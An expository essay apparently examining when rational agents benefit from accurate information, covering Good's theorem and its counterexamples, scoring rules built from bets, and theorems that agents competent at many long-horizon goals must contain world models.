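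### Where the theorem fails

The proof relies on many assumptions. The observation must require no money or time and use up no other opportunities. The agent must care about what its acts bring about, not about what it knows. Observing must not change the state of the world or the acts available, either directly or through other people's reactions. The agent must have a single credence in each state and rank acts by expected utility, using a decision theory like Savage's, in which the states do not depend on the act. Exactly one of the possible results must be true, and the agent must learn which. Finally, the agent must be sure in advance that it will update correctly on the result and then choose the best act.

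Most observations use some resources. The collector should give up at most one stamp for the clerk's note, or at most two for a note that is always right. As Ahmed and Salow remark, nobody has to check a tax return with every accountant. Storing and processing information also uses resources, so an agent might even prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for knowledge of its own.

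Some agents also care about what they know. Suppose a buyer faces the same choice as the collector but enjoys the suspense, so that reading the note takes away enjoyment worth three stamps to her, whatever she then buys. Reading it is worth 7 − 3 = 4 to her, and buying the packet unread is worth 6, so the note leaves her two stamps worse off, although it was worth one stamp to the collector. An agent that loved knowledge would depart from the theorem in the other direction, and might pay for the note even when the packet held nine stamps.

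Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so she would then read the biography and enjoy herself less (Kelly's unseen film is a similar case). She doesn't care who the villain is, only that she doesn't know. One could say that reading the novel in suspense and reading it knowing the ending are different acts. That protects the theorem, but only because the summary then removes one of her available acts, and the proof assumes that information removes none.

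Gathering information can also change the world. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but that test used up the match.

More often, other people change the terms they offer because of what the agent learns. Suppose a seller offers a collector an unopened album for the equivalent of four stamps, and the album is equally likely to be worth ten stamps or nothing. Buying it unopened gains the collector one stamp on average. If the collector opens it first while the seller watches, the seller asks ten for a full album and cannot sell an empty one, so the collector gains nothing. If the collector could look in secret, it would buy only full albums and gain three on average. Compared with buying unopened, looking first therefore gains the collector two more stamps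 if the seller does not find out and one fewer if he does. Negotiators who stay ignorant on purpose are usually avoiding this kind of loss.

Bostrom has also written about information hazards, which are risks of harm from true information. One of his examples appears in *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs*. Anyone in the Soviet Union who knew that Stalin's wife had not died of appendicitis understood some people's motives better, but was in great danger if the secret police came. An agent that could perfectly conceal what it knew would have less reason to avoid such information. People are rather bad at hiding what they know, and machines whose workings others can inspect might be no better.

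An agent can lose by looking even if nobody will react to what it learns, because someone may have predicted whether it would look. In one of Schwarz's cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box and may first check whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, and $2 in the white box if she did not, leaving the other box empty. Before deciding whether to check, the agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, so it values the black box at 50 cents and the white box at $1. If it doesn't check, it will take the white box. If it does check, it will treat its own checking as evidence that the predictor expected this, and will take the black box, which it now values less.

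This calculation uses causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would cause. In evidential decision theory, an act's value also depends on what it would indicate, which conflicts with Good's theorem in Newcomb's problem. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second, transparent box holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because taking only that box is good evidence that it holds the million.

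Suppose someone offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box. Whatever it saw, the agent would then take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Accepting the offer is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and Skyrms concludes that the agent would refuse. He thinks Good's theorem can hold in causal decision theory if one defines the states carefully. Schwarz finds the argument incomplete and gives the rain case as one reason to doubt it.

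### Caution, vagueness and bad judgment

A cautious agent might reject the clerk's free note even if nobody else knew about it. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes. To value a gamble, it starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function is the square, a favorable note makes the album worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so the agent would buy the album instead of the six-stamp packet.

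Before it reads the note, however, the agent sees that reading it and acting on it would give a 10% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of six stamps and a 40% chance of ten. This is worth 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 it can have for certain. The agent knows that after a favorable note it would take a gamble it now thinks too risky, so it would rather not read the note.

People often have preferences that Buchak's theory permits and expected utility theory forbids. Ahmed and Salow use a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, with a lottery of 100 tickets. Most people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble that pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. But if the 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, most prefer ten tickets that pay $5 million to eleven that pay $1 million.

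Suppose someone with both preferences can find out for free whether the winning ticket is among the 89. If it is, the two options in each choice are equally good. If it is not, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The person cannot then prefer the million in one choice and the gamble in the other, so in at least one choice, finding out would make them willing to take the option they now reject.

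A bookie could charge someone who prefers not to know something for withholding it, and some philosophers take this as proof that the preference is irrational. Ahmed and Salow leave the question open. Inconclusive evidence can move a credence away from the truth as well as toward it. Classical decision theory implies that the benefits of such evidence always outweigh this risk, but the two sides disagree about whether an agent must weigh risks that way.

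Vague beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent is exactly 50% confident that the album is full, but has no idea how reliable the note is and allows every reliability from 0 to 100%. If the packet holds four stamps, the agent prefers the album, which has an expected value of five stamps. Once it has read the note, favorable or not, its credence that the album is full covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If it judges each act by the lowest expected value those credences allow, it now values the album at 0 and chooses the packet, so it ends up with one stamp fewer on average than if it had not read the free note.

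That is only one possible rule for imprecise credences. But Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) shows that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise credences in general, given the plausible decision theories proposed so far. The result depends partly on how an agent should plan for its own later choices, which is controversial.

An agent that expects to misuse evidence has a more ordinary reason to avoid it. If the collector were sure to do the opposite of what the note recommended, reading it would be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 stamps instead of 6. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act. People make milder mistakes. A student with a thesis to write might be better off not knowing where the best parties are, and someone who meets five blue-haired residents of a city may wrongly conclude from these true observations that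 everybody there has blue hair. These cases matter a great deal for advice to people, but they are weak evidence about what a fully rational agent has reason to do.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case that doesn't require any such mistake. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance rules out every direction except the true one and its two neighbors. If the hand points to 53, the agent is left with 52, 53 and 54, and becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If the hand points to an even number, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay $1. The agent buys neither bet if it doesn't look, but is certain to buy the losing one if it does.

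To bet against its own impression, the agent would have to know that it was left with exactly 52, 53 and 54, and if it knew that, it could work out that the hand was at 53. On Ahmed and Salow's account, a glance is not precise enough to tell the agent exactly which positions it is left with. Some philosophers would reject this description because they hold that an agent can always tell what its evidence is. The theorem is safe from this example only if they are right about how perception works.

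### Whether false beliefs can pay

Benefiting from false beliefs is different from avoiding some facts. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, suggests that an agent might be able to get what it wants without true beliefs. It compares this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection need not produce creatures that track the truth, since it favors whatever helps their genes survive.

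In the usual examples, some errors do more harm than others. A hiker sees a curved shape on the path and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is a viper. Suppose jumping back is a loss of 1 and stepping on a viper is a loss of 100. Walking on then has an expected loss of 10, so she should jump, as she should whenever her credence is above 0.01. She will jump away from many sticks, and so may seem to overestimate the chance that they are vipers.

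But she can jump without believing that the stick is a viper. Her accurate credence of 0.1 is enough to justify jumping. A false credence of 0.9 would produce the same jump and might then lead her to abandon the walk or close the path to everyone else. Caution is justified when one mistake would be worse than the other, and an agent that can separate its beliefs from its actions does not need a false belief to act cautiously. A very simple animal might have only one mechanism for both, but it is doubtful whether that mechanism counts as a belief.

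Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett take this reply into account in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), where they look for false beliefs that evolution favored for their effects. They exclude delusions caused by a malfunction, the ordinary errors of a mind with limited information, and beliefs that a policy of cautious action could replace. The only candidates left are positive illusions, which are inflated views of one's own qualities, control and prospects.

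Such illusions could plausibly help someone persist, but it is harder to show that they do, because healthy and successful people already have more to be optimistic about.

The philosopher William James gave a clear example of how confidence can help. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a dangerous leap, and has no evidence that he can make it. Confidence will steady his feet, while doubt will make him hesitate until he jumps trembling and falls. He might do well to refuse even free statistics on how many climbers had died attempting the leap, because reading them could change his own chance of making it. The theorem assumes that looking at evidence has no such effect.

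Suppose climbers who expect to succeed do so 90% of the time, and climbers who doubt it succeed 20% of the time. A credence of 0.9 is then accurate for a climber who has it, and so is a credence of 0.2. A climber who wants to live can therefore choose the higher credence without losing any accuracy. He would have to give up some accuracy only if confidence above 0.9 improved his chances further. For example, if complete certainty raised his chance of success to 95%, being certain would make him slightly overconfident but more likely to survive.

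A comment on *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* describes the same effect in reverse. The writer had used recorded predictions to track daily and yearly goals, and had almost stopped underestimating how long business plans would take. After the birth of a first child, they began to miss their goals and forecast that several important projects would probably fail. These forecasts destroyed their motivation, and they kept failing for months. This is one person's story, as the writer admits, but it illustrates how a well-founded forecast can help bring about what it predicts.

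Even when overconfidence helps, an agent that chose it deliberately would need accurate beliefs about when it helps. A climber may survive a leap because he is certain he can make it, but he may die if he is just as certain that a frayed rope will hold. An agent that performed just as well when it had doubts would gain nothing from false confidence in either case.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a much broader claim, that "fitness beats truth". In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, artificial creatures compete for territories containing different amounts of a resource. Some perceive the amounts, while others perceive only coarse categories based on how much the resource would benefit them. More successful strategies spread through the population. When a moderate amount is best, as with water, the creatures that perceive only these categories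 can drive the others to extinction.

Suppose the amount of water in a territory runs from 0 to 100, and 50 is ideal. A creature that can tell only whether the amount is above or below 50 learns nothing useful, because both halves contain good and bad territories. One that can tell whether the amount is near 50 or far from it learns what it needs. The second creature's perceptions are no less true than the first's. It does better because it uses its limited senses on a difference that affects its choices, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect.

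Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and others published a mathematical version in 2021. Their truth strategy finds the most probable state of each territory and compares the benefits in those states. Suppose one territory has a 40% chance of being in a state worth 10 and a 30% chance of being in each of two states worth nothing, while another is certainly worth 6. The truth strategy compares 10 with 6, ignoring the other possible states, and picks the first territory, which yields 4 on average. The fitness strategy averages over all the states and picks the second. An agent with accurate credences that maximized expected utility would also pick the second.

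The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's argument works only for creatures that respond to a single cue. A creature that must combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful does best by first forming a picture of the objective facts. In simulations by Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022), accurate perception also had the advantage when the creatures' goals varied. False beliefs can help an agent in particular circumstances, but Hoffman's models are poor evidence that they help in general.

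### How far the means claim holds

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips suggests that an agent can have reason to seek accurate predictions even when its goal is easy, which the example of free stamp deliveries put in doubt. After making the paperclips, the agent could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were really 32. Each check would add less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. It could stop if checking used resources that mattered more to its goal than reducing the remaining doubt, or if it was already certain.

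The means claim is therefore too strong to hold for every rational agent. The idle collector gains nothing from learning auction prices if no answer could change what it does, and the crime reader and the watched buyer have reasons to avoid an answer that would change what they do. A conditional version still holds. An agent has reason to seek accurate predictions when they might improve its choices enough to outweigh the resources they take and anything it loses by knowing or by letting others see that it knows. This condition applies to many agents with very different goals, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to want accuracy about everything.

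An agent with other goals may not need the accurate belief itself. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. For example, someone could program a computer to bet on heads or tails according to a coin's material, without ever learning what the material is. This can't make the agent worse off by its own lights, because it can still choose the same act whatever the answer is.

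The principle also applies to the unmarked clock. An agent that could freely set a device to bet on odd when the hand was at an odd number, and on even otherwise, would win 40 cents every time. Forming an accurate belief is usually the most convenient way to match one's actions to the facts, but a collector could also let an expert bid for it without ever hearing the expert's reasons. It would have to find the right expert for each kind of decision, though, which is hard for an agent that does not yet know what decisions it will face.

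## Why an agent that can do many things must model the world

An agent that knows which decisions it will face needs accurate beliefs only about what affects those decisions. A stamp collector that will bid on one lot at one auction can be wrong about every other lot without ending up with fewer stamps. When an agent doesn't know which decisions it will face, it is harder to tell in advance which errors are harmless, and when it might face almost any decision, very few are. Two mathematical results make this precise. One concerns what such an agent has reason to want, and the other concerns what an agent must contain if it is good at many things.

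### A scoring rule made of bets

Suppose a dealer offers the collector a ticket that pays $1 if a mail ship arrives by Friday and nothing otherwise. The dealer picks a price at random between $0 and $1, with every price equally likely. If the collector's credence that the ship will arrive by Friday is *p*, the ticket is worth *p* dollars to the collector, so it buys when the price is below *p*.

A rival already knows whether the ship will arrive. If it will, the rival buys at any price. The collector refuses whenever the price *q* is above *p*, and each time it misses a profit of 1 − *q*. Averaged over all the possible prices, it falls short of the rival by

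$$\int_p^1 (1-q)\,dq = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

If the ship will not arrive, the rival never buys. The collector buys whenever the price is below *p* and loses what it paid, so its average shortfall is

$$\int_0^p q\,dq = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

Each of these is half the Brier score. With a credence of 0.8, the collector falls short by 2 cents on average if the ship arrives and 32 cents if it doesn't. The collector only wants money for stamps, but it ranks credences exactly as it would if it wanted a low Brier score. If its evidence supports a credence of 0.8 but it holds 0.5, it will refuse tickets priced between 50 and 80 cents that it should buy, which costs it an average of 4.5 cents for every ticket the dealer offers.

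L. J. Savage connected scoring rules with choices among bets in 1971, and Mark Schervish proved a general theorem in 1989. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to explain why an agent with purely practical aims would care about accuracy.

Many decisions that don't look like bets still work like them. In an example from Levinstein, if Alice takes an umbrella, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should take it when her credence in rain is above 2/5. Leaving it at home on a wet day loses her 3 more than taking it would have, and taking it on a dry day loses her 2 more than leaving it. A $2 ticket that paid $5 if it rained would present her with the same choice.

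Each such decision has a threshold *q*, which is the credence at which the agent should switch from one option to the other. Schervish's theorem uses a function *m*(*q*) that combines how likely the agent is to face a decision with a threshold near *q* and how much would be at stake. Its expected loss from holding credence *x* in a proposition is then

$$g_1(x)=\int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad\text{or}\qquad g_0(x)=\int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

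depending on whether the proposition is true or false. If *m* is above zero almost everywhere, the resulting rule is strictly proper, which means that an agent expects to do worse with any credence other than its own. Apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule corresponds to some function *m*.

This helps with a puzzle for philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake. Plain distance from the truth rewards exaggeration, even though it seems a natural measure of inaccuracy. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.8, the expected distance is 0.32 for someone who holds 0.8 and only 0.2 for someone who rounds up to certainty. Levinstein thinks such measures are hard to rule out by reflecting on accuracy alone. An agent that wants to choose well can easily reject this one, because someone who rounded up to certainty would pay 95 cents for the collector's ticket.

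The Brier score suits an agent that gives equal weight to every threshold. The log score, another common rule, penalizes an agent by the negative logarithm of its credence in what happened. It suits agents whose important decisions have thresholds near 0 or 1. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that their house will burn down this year should be willing to pay far more for insurance than someone who puts it at 0.01%, although their Brier scores will be nearly the same if the house doesn't burn down.

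The range of decisions can also change which evidence is most useful. Levinstein imagines that Alice is 50% confident her baseball team will win. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or make an inquiry that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 if she looks up the pitcher and 0.2 if she makes the inquiry, so she should look up the pitcher by that measure. She should make the inquiry by the log score, because its expected penalty is about 0.55, compared with 0.56 for looking up the pitcher. Good's theorem implies that either would be worth having for free, but it doesn't determine which is worth more.

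An agent that faces a narrow range of decisions can make large errors in its credences without harm. If the dealer always picked a price between 40 and 60 cents, collectors with credences of 0.7 and 0.95 would both buy every ticket. If the evidence supports 0.95, the collector with a credence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.11 instead of 0.0475, but its error costs it no money because it makes the same purchases. The function *m* is zero outside the range of prices, so the rule that measures the collector's losses is proper but not strictly proper.

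The derivation excludes cases in which beliefs have other effects. It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that neither its credence nor its choice affects the event, and that it doesn't care which credence it has. James's climber violates the second assumption, and the reader who enjoys suspense violates the third. The argument also gives no reason to be equally accurate about everything. Few people will ever face a decision that depends on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so errors about this hardly matter, though the same question about Boracay might matter a great deal to Bostrom's sand counter.

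### Recovering a world model from a policy

Someone who saw the collector buy a ticket at 79 cents and refuse one at 81 could work out that its credence was about 0.8. An observer who sees an agent's choices at enough different prices can work out what it believes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses choices in a similar way to prove a theorem about agents that pursue goals over many steps. Roughly, if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of such goals, anyone who knows how it would act can recover a predictive model of its environment.

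The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action, and these transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, although this may take many steps. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be. The agent's policy determines its next action based on the goal it has been given and what has happened so far.

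The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence, so that the agent must achieve one after another, or as alternatives, so that achieving either is enough. The depth *n* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should look for the engineer, so a competent robot's choice indicates which plan is more likely to succeed.

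If an agent has a failure rate of δ, its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. An agent can therefore meet the definition even if it often fails at goals that no agent could achieve reliably.

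Suppose the environment contains a machine that delivers a rare stamp on 30% of pulls. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then get the rare stamp on at most *k* of its next 50 pulls, or press a red button and then get it on more than *k* of them. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, so the experimenter only needs to see that action.

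When *k* is 0, a competent agent will press red, because 50 pulls will almost certainly produce at least one rare stamp. Green becomes more attractive as *k* rises. The chance of getting at most 14 rare stamps is about 45%, and the chance of getting at most 15 is about 57%, so an optimal agent switches to green when *k* reaches 15. The experimenter divides 15 by 50 to estimate the chance of a rare stamp on each pull at 0.30. An agent with a failure rate of 0.25 might switch at 14, 15 or 16, because the two options are then almost equally likely to succeed, so the experimenter's estimate would be between 0.28 and 0.32.

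Each value of *k* does the same job as a price in the dealer's bets, by setting a threshold and seeing which side the agent takes. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome until she has a model of the whole environment. Theorem 1 limits how far each estimate can be from the true transition probability *P*:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

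With a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Depth 101 means 50 pulls, with two sub-goals for each pull and one for pressing the button.

Deeper goals can make up for an agent's unreliability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the same limit of 0.07 applies if it maintains that rate up to depth 901. Even an optimal agent, however, can ignore rare events if its goals are not deep enough. If the machine delivered the rare stamp once in a thousand pulls, an agent facing 50 pulls would do best to bet on getting none, so the experimenter would estimate the stamp's probability as zero.

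The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained, and whether or not its preferences are consistent. It also avoids a problem in the salerooms example, where two agents with very different credences made the same choices because their values differed too. The experimenter doesn't have to guess what the agent values, because she sets the goal and knows what counts as achieving it.

The procedure recovers the real transition probabilities only if the agent is actually competent. A counter-inductor, which expects past patterns not to continue, would fail too many of its goals in a steady environment to qualify. If we assume only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, which may be wrong.

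The original proof covers only deterministic agents, which always do the same thing in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random if its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which button to press, and did everything else perfectly, would succeed half the time whatever the machine's true probability was. Its failure rate could therefore be one half or less even though its first action revealed nothing about that probability.

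Randomness does make the estimates worse. With the same failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error for a true probability of 0.5 can reach about 0.12 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part, and proves that it holds for agents competent at far fewer goals. Partial observation was the main gap that Richens and colleagues had acknowledged, and it matters because hardly any real agent sees the whole state of its surroundings.

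### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. Longer training made the agents better at deep goals and the recovered models more accurate. For goals of depth 50, the mean error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of training to 0.034 after 10,000.

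Asking deeper questions reduced the error only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but was still 0.031 at depth 600. This would be expected if the procedure was recovering what the agents had learned, since questioning them could not make their own estimates more accurate.

Every group included goals at which the agents failed completely, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging for its use on real systems. But all of the agents planned with an explicit model built from their training records. The experimenters hid this model from the procedure and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' behavior. This is good evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't show that an agent without a built-in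 model would develop one, so that conclusion rests on the theorem alone.

### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

For depth 1, the formula in Theorem 1 gives no useful limit. A better proof would not change this, because a second theorem shows that agents concerned only with the next step can do without a model. A myopic goal requires the agent to reach one of a chosen set of states immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy puts no limit on the transition probabilities.

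In the simplest case, every action available in a state has the same effects. Any action is then optimal, whether the chance of a given outcome is 1%, 50% or 99%, so we can't infer that chance from the agent's choices. More generally, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is best. For example, a collector that wants a rare stamp today should visit whichever of two dealers is more likely to have one, whether their chances are 60% and 40% or 90% and 10%.

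The bettor who considers one ticket at a time is also short-sighted, yet its losses depended on its exact credence because each ticket had a known price to compare with that credence. A myopic goal has no such threshold. Deeper goals supply one through repetition, since an outcome's probability determines whether it is likely to occur more than 15 times in 50. Facing many different thresholds forces an agent to be accurate, and planning ahead is one way to encounter them.

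A long-sighted agent with only one goal may also manage without a general model. Suppose one lever is always the most likely to produce a stamp, whatever has happened before. A stamp collector that always pulls it will get as many stamps as possible, but we can't work out from its policy how often the lever works. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue whatever goal they are given, so being very good at pursuing a single terminal goal, such as getting stamps, is not enough for it to apply.

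In a complicated world, though, one terminal goal can lead to many intermediate ones. To get the most stamps, a collector may have to catch trains, outbid rivals, insure its albums and judge whether a dealer is honest, and the tasks it faces will change from week to week. A collector that handled all of them well over long periods would be much closer to the agents in the theorem. This is a reasonable argument that very capable agents with simple goals will have broad models, but it depends on the environment and would fail for a collector that received all its stamps by post without having to do anything.

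### What it means to contain a model

The theorem shows that someone who knew how the agent would respond to every goal could work out a model of the world from those responses. Similarly, a reader could infer a good deal about how long each road takes from a complete book of the fastest driving routes, even if the book gave no times. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model. A machine that looked up its actions in an enormous table, which listed the right action for each goal and each possible history, would satisfy the theorem even though no part of it would calculate a probability or predict anything.

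Richens and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. No real machine could store such a table for more than a toy environment, so a capable agent presumably produces its actions in some more compact way. Planning with a model is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent does this. Finding out requires examining the agent's internal workings.

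In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which is evidence that the network was using it. But a representation of the current board is less than a model of how the board will change. Methods like this also often rely on a second program trained to read the network's activity, so it can be unclear which of the two contains the model.

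Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had earlier claimed a much stronger conclusion from much weaker assumptions. They published their good regulator theorem in the 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room. They actually proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically. They then interpreted the regulator's rule for choosing actions as a model of the system, since it assigns an action to each state.

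Richens and colleagues point out that the rule could assign the same action to every state. If the best way to keep an album dry is to run a dehumidifier all the time, a switch stuck in the "on" position is a perfect regulator. The switch is deterministic, but nobody could learn from it how humidity changes. The newer theorem avoids this objection because it recovers transition probabilities, which a person could use to simulate the environment.

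Savage's foundations for decision theory have a related limit. He showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one can describe it as maximizing expected utility relative to some set of credences. This doesn't mean the credences are accurate or that the agent learned anything. It may be possible to assign beliefs and desires even to a machine that acts completely at random.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents what causes what, as well as what tends to follow what. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and changes the goals. Together, the two theorems imply that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals.

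Suppose every week a magazine either praises a stamp or doesn't, and its price is either high or low. A collector who knows how often each combination occurs, given what happened the week before and what they did themselves, can plan for any goal as long as things go on as usual. They don't have to know whether praise raises the price or a high price attracts praise. But if the magazine closes, only a collector who knows which causes which can tell what will happen to the price.

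### The case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking around doesn't need an internal map, because it can respond directly to what it senses. Brooks thought all intelligent behavior could arise from such loops of perception and action. Later systems that learned to perform a wide range of tasks without an explicit model seemed to support him.

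Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. An engineer may leave out an explicit model, but if the resulting agent achieves varied goals over many steps, its policy will contain the same information, and learning that policy is at least as hard as learning the model. This also implies that nobody can train an agent with a guaranteed level of success at long and varied tasks in an environment whose workings can't be learned.

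The theorem on myopic agents supports Brooks in the case of a robot that only avoids obstacles and follows walls, because such a robot has few goals and most of them concern the next moment. For a more capable robot, he could accept that an observer can extract a model from its behavior but deny that the robot itself represents anything. The theorem on more capable agents rules out the claim that the robot manages without the information in that model, but it leaves the question of representation largely open.

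Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of the effects of actions, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The claim that a competent agent must have a world model is close to trivial if the definition is broad enough, but it is substantial if a world model means accurate estimates of what will follow each action, which Theorem 1 provides.

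### Models that leave things out

Zhu also observes that a model only has to capture what is relevant to its purpose, as an atmospheric model does for weather forecasting. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, this idea has a precise form called value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same expected rewards for all the policies and payoffs under consideration, even if it is wrong about everything else. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess, plans with a model trained only to predict rewards, good moves and who is likely to win, so it doesn't have to predict what the board will look like.

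A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong. Suppose every packet in a shop holds exactly six stamps, but the collector believes that each is equally likely to hold twelve or none. The average is six either way, so the error doesn't matter if the collector only wants to maximize the average number of stamps it gets. But if someone asks it to get at least ten stamps from one packet, it will think it has a 50% chance of succeeding, although the task is impossible.

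As the range of goals grows, fewer inaccurate models remain value-equivalent to the real environment. Similarly, a credence of 0.7 was as good as 0.95 until the dealer's tickets began to cost more than 70 cents. The goals in Theorem 1 are varied enough to rule out almost all inaccuracy, because they can involve any state, any action and any number of repetitions. A real agent has a narrower range of tasks. If none of them depends on the color of the auctioneer's tie, the agent can be very capable without being able to predict that color.

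We also can't assume that an ordinary, slightly flawed agent's failure rate will stay the same as its goals get deeper. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This is partly because small shortfalls can accumulate. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at one step will do only about 37% as well as possible at a hundred such steps in a row, and less than 1% as well at five hundred.

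Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent's competence one transition at a time. Their test uses goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability, and it checks whether the agent's choices fit the true probability. If the agent passes, the estimate implied by its choices must be close to the true value, even if the agent performs badly elsewhere. For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, ten repetitions limit the error to about 0.09, compared with about 0.17 under the earlier method. With more repetitions, however, the earlier limit falls toward zero, while the new one stays above 0.03.

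They also tested the idea in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent regularly found nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The result fits the theory, but certifying a transition requires its true probability, or a good estimate of it. The test is therefore useful for checking an agent in a simulator that people already understand, but much less so for finding out whether an agent understands something that people don't.

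Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would be good. An observer who assumes the agent planned well might then conclude that it believes this coherent but false model, when it may only have planned badly.

The competence claim, which was about every sufficiently capable agent, holds much better for agents that can achieve many different goals over many steps. The policy of such an agent contains accurate information about the transitions its success depends on, and this information becomes more precise as the agent's goals become deeper and its failures rarer. The theorems don't support the claim if an agent can count as "capable" for being very good at one thing, or at getting what it wants in the next moment, and optimal myopic agents are a counterexample.

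The proofs depend on how often an agent succeeds, not on whether it values prediction. A competent enough stamp collector would meet their conditions as fully as an agent devoted to science, so the proofs don't support the final-value claim.

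## What happens when accuracy is the final goal

Unlike the stamp collector, which predicts well without caring about prediction, an agent could have accuracy as its only terminal goal. Such an agent may be more accurate overall with a credence that its evidence doesn't support, if holding or announcing that credence changes the event or what the agent goes on to learn. An agent gets its lowest expected Brier score by adopting the credence its evidence supports, but that result takes the event as given and considers one credence at a time.

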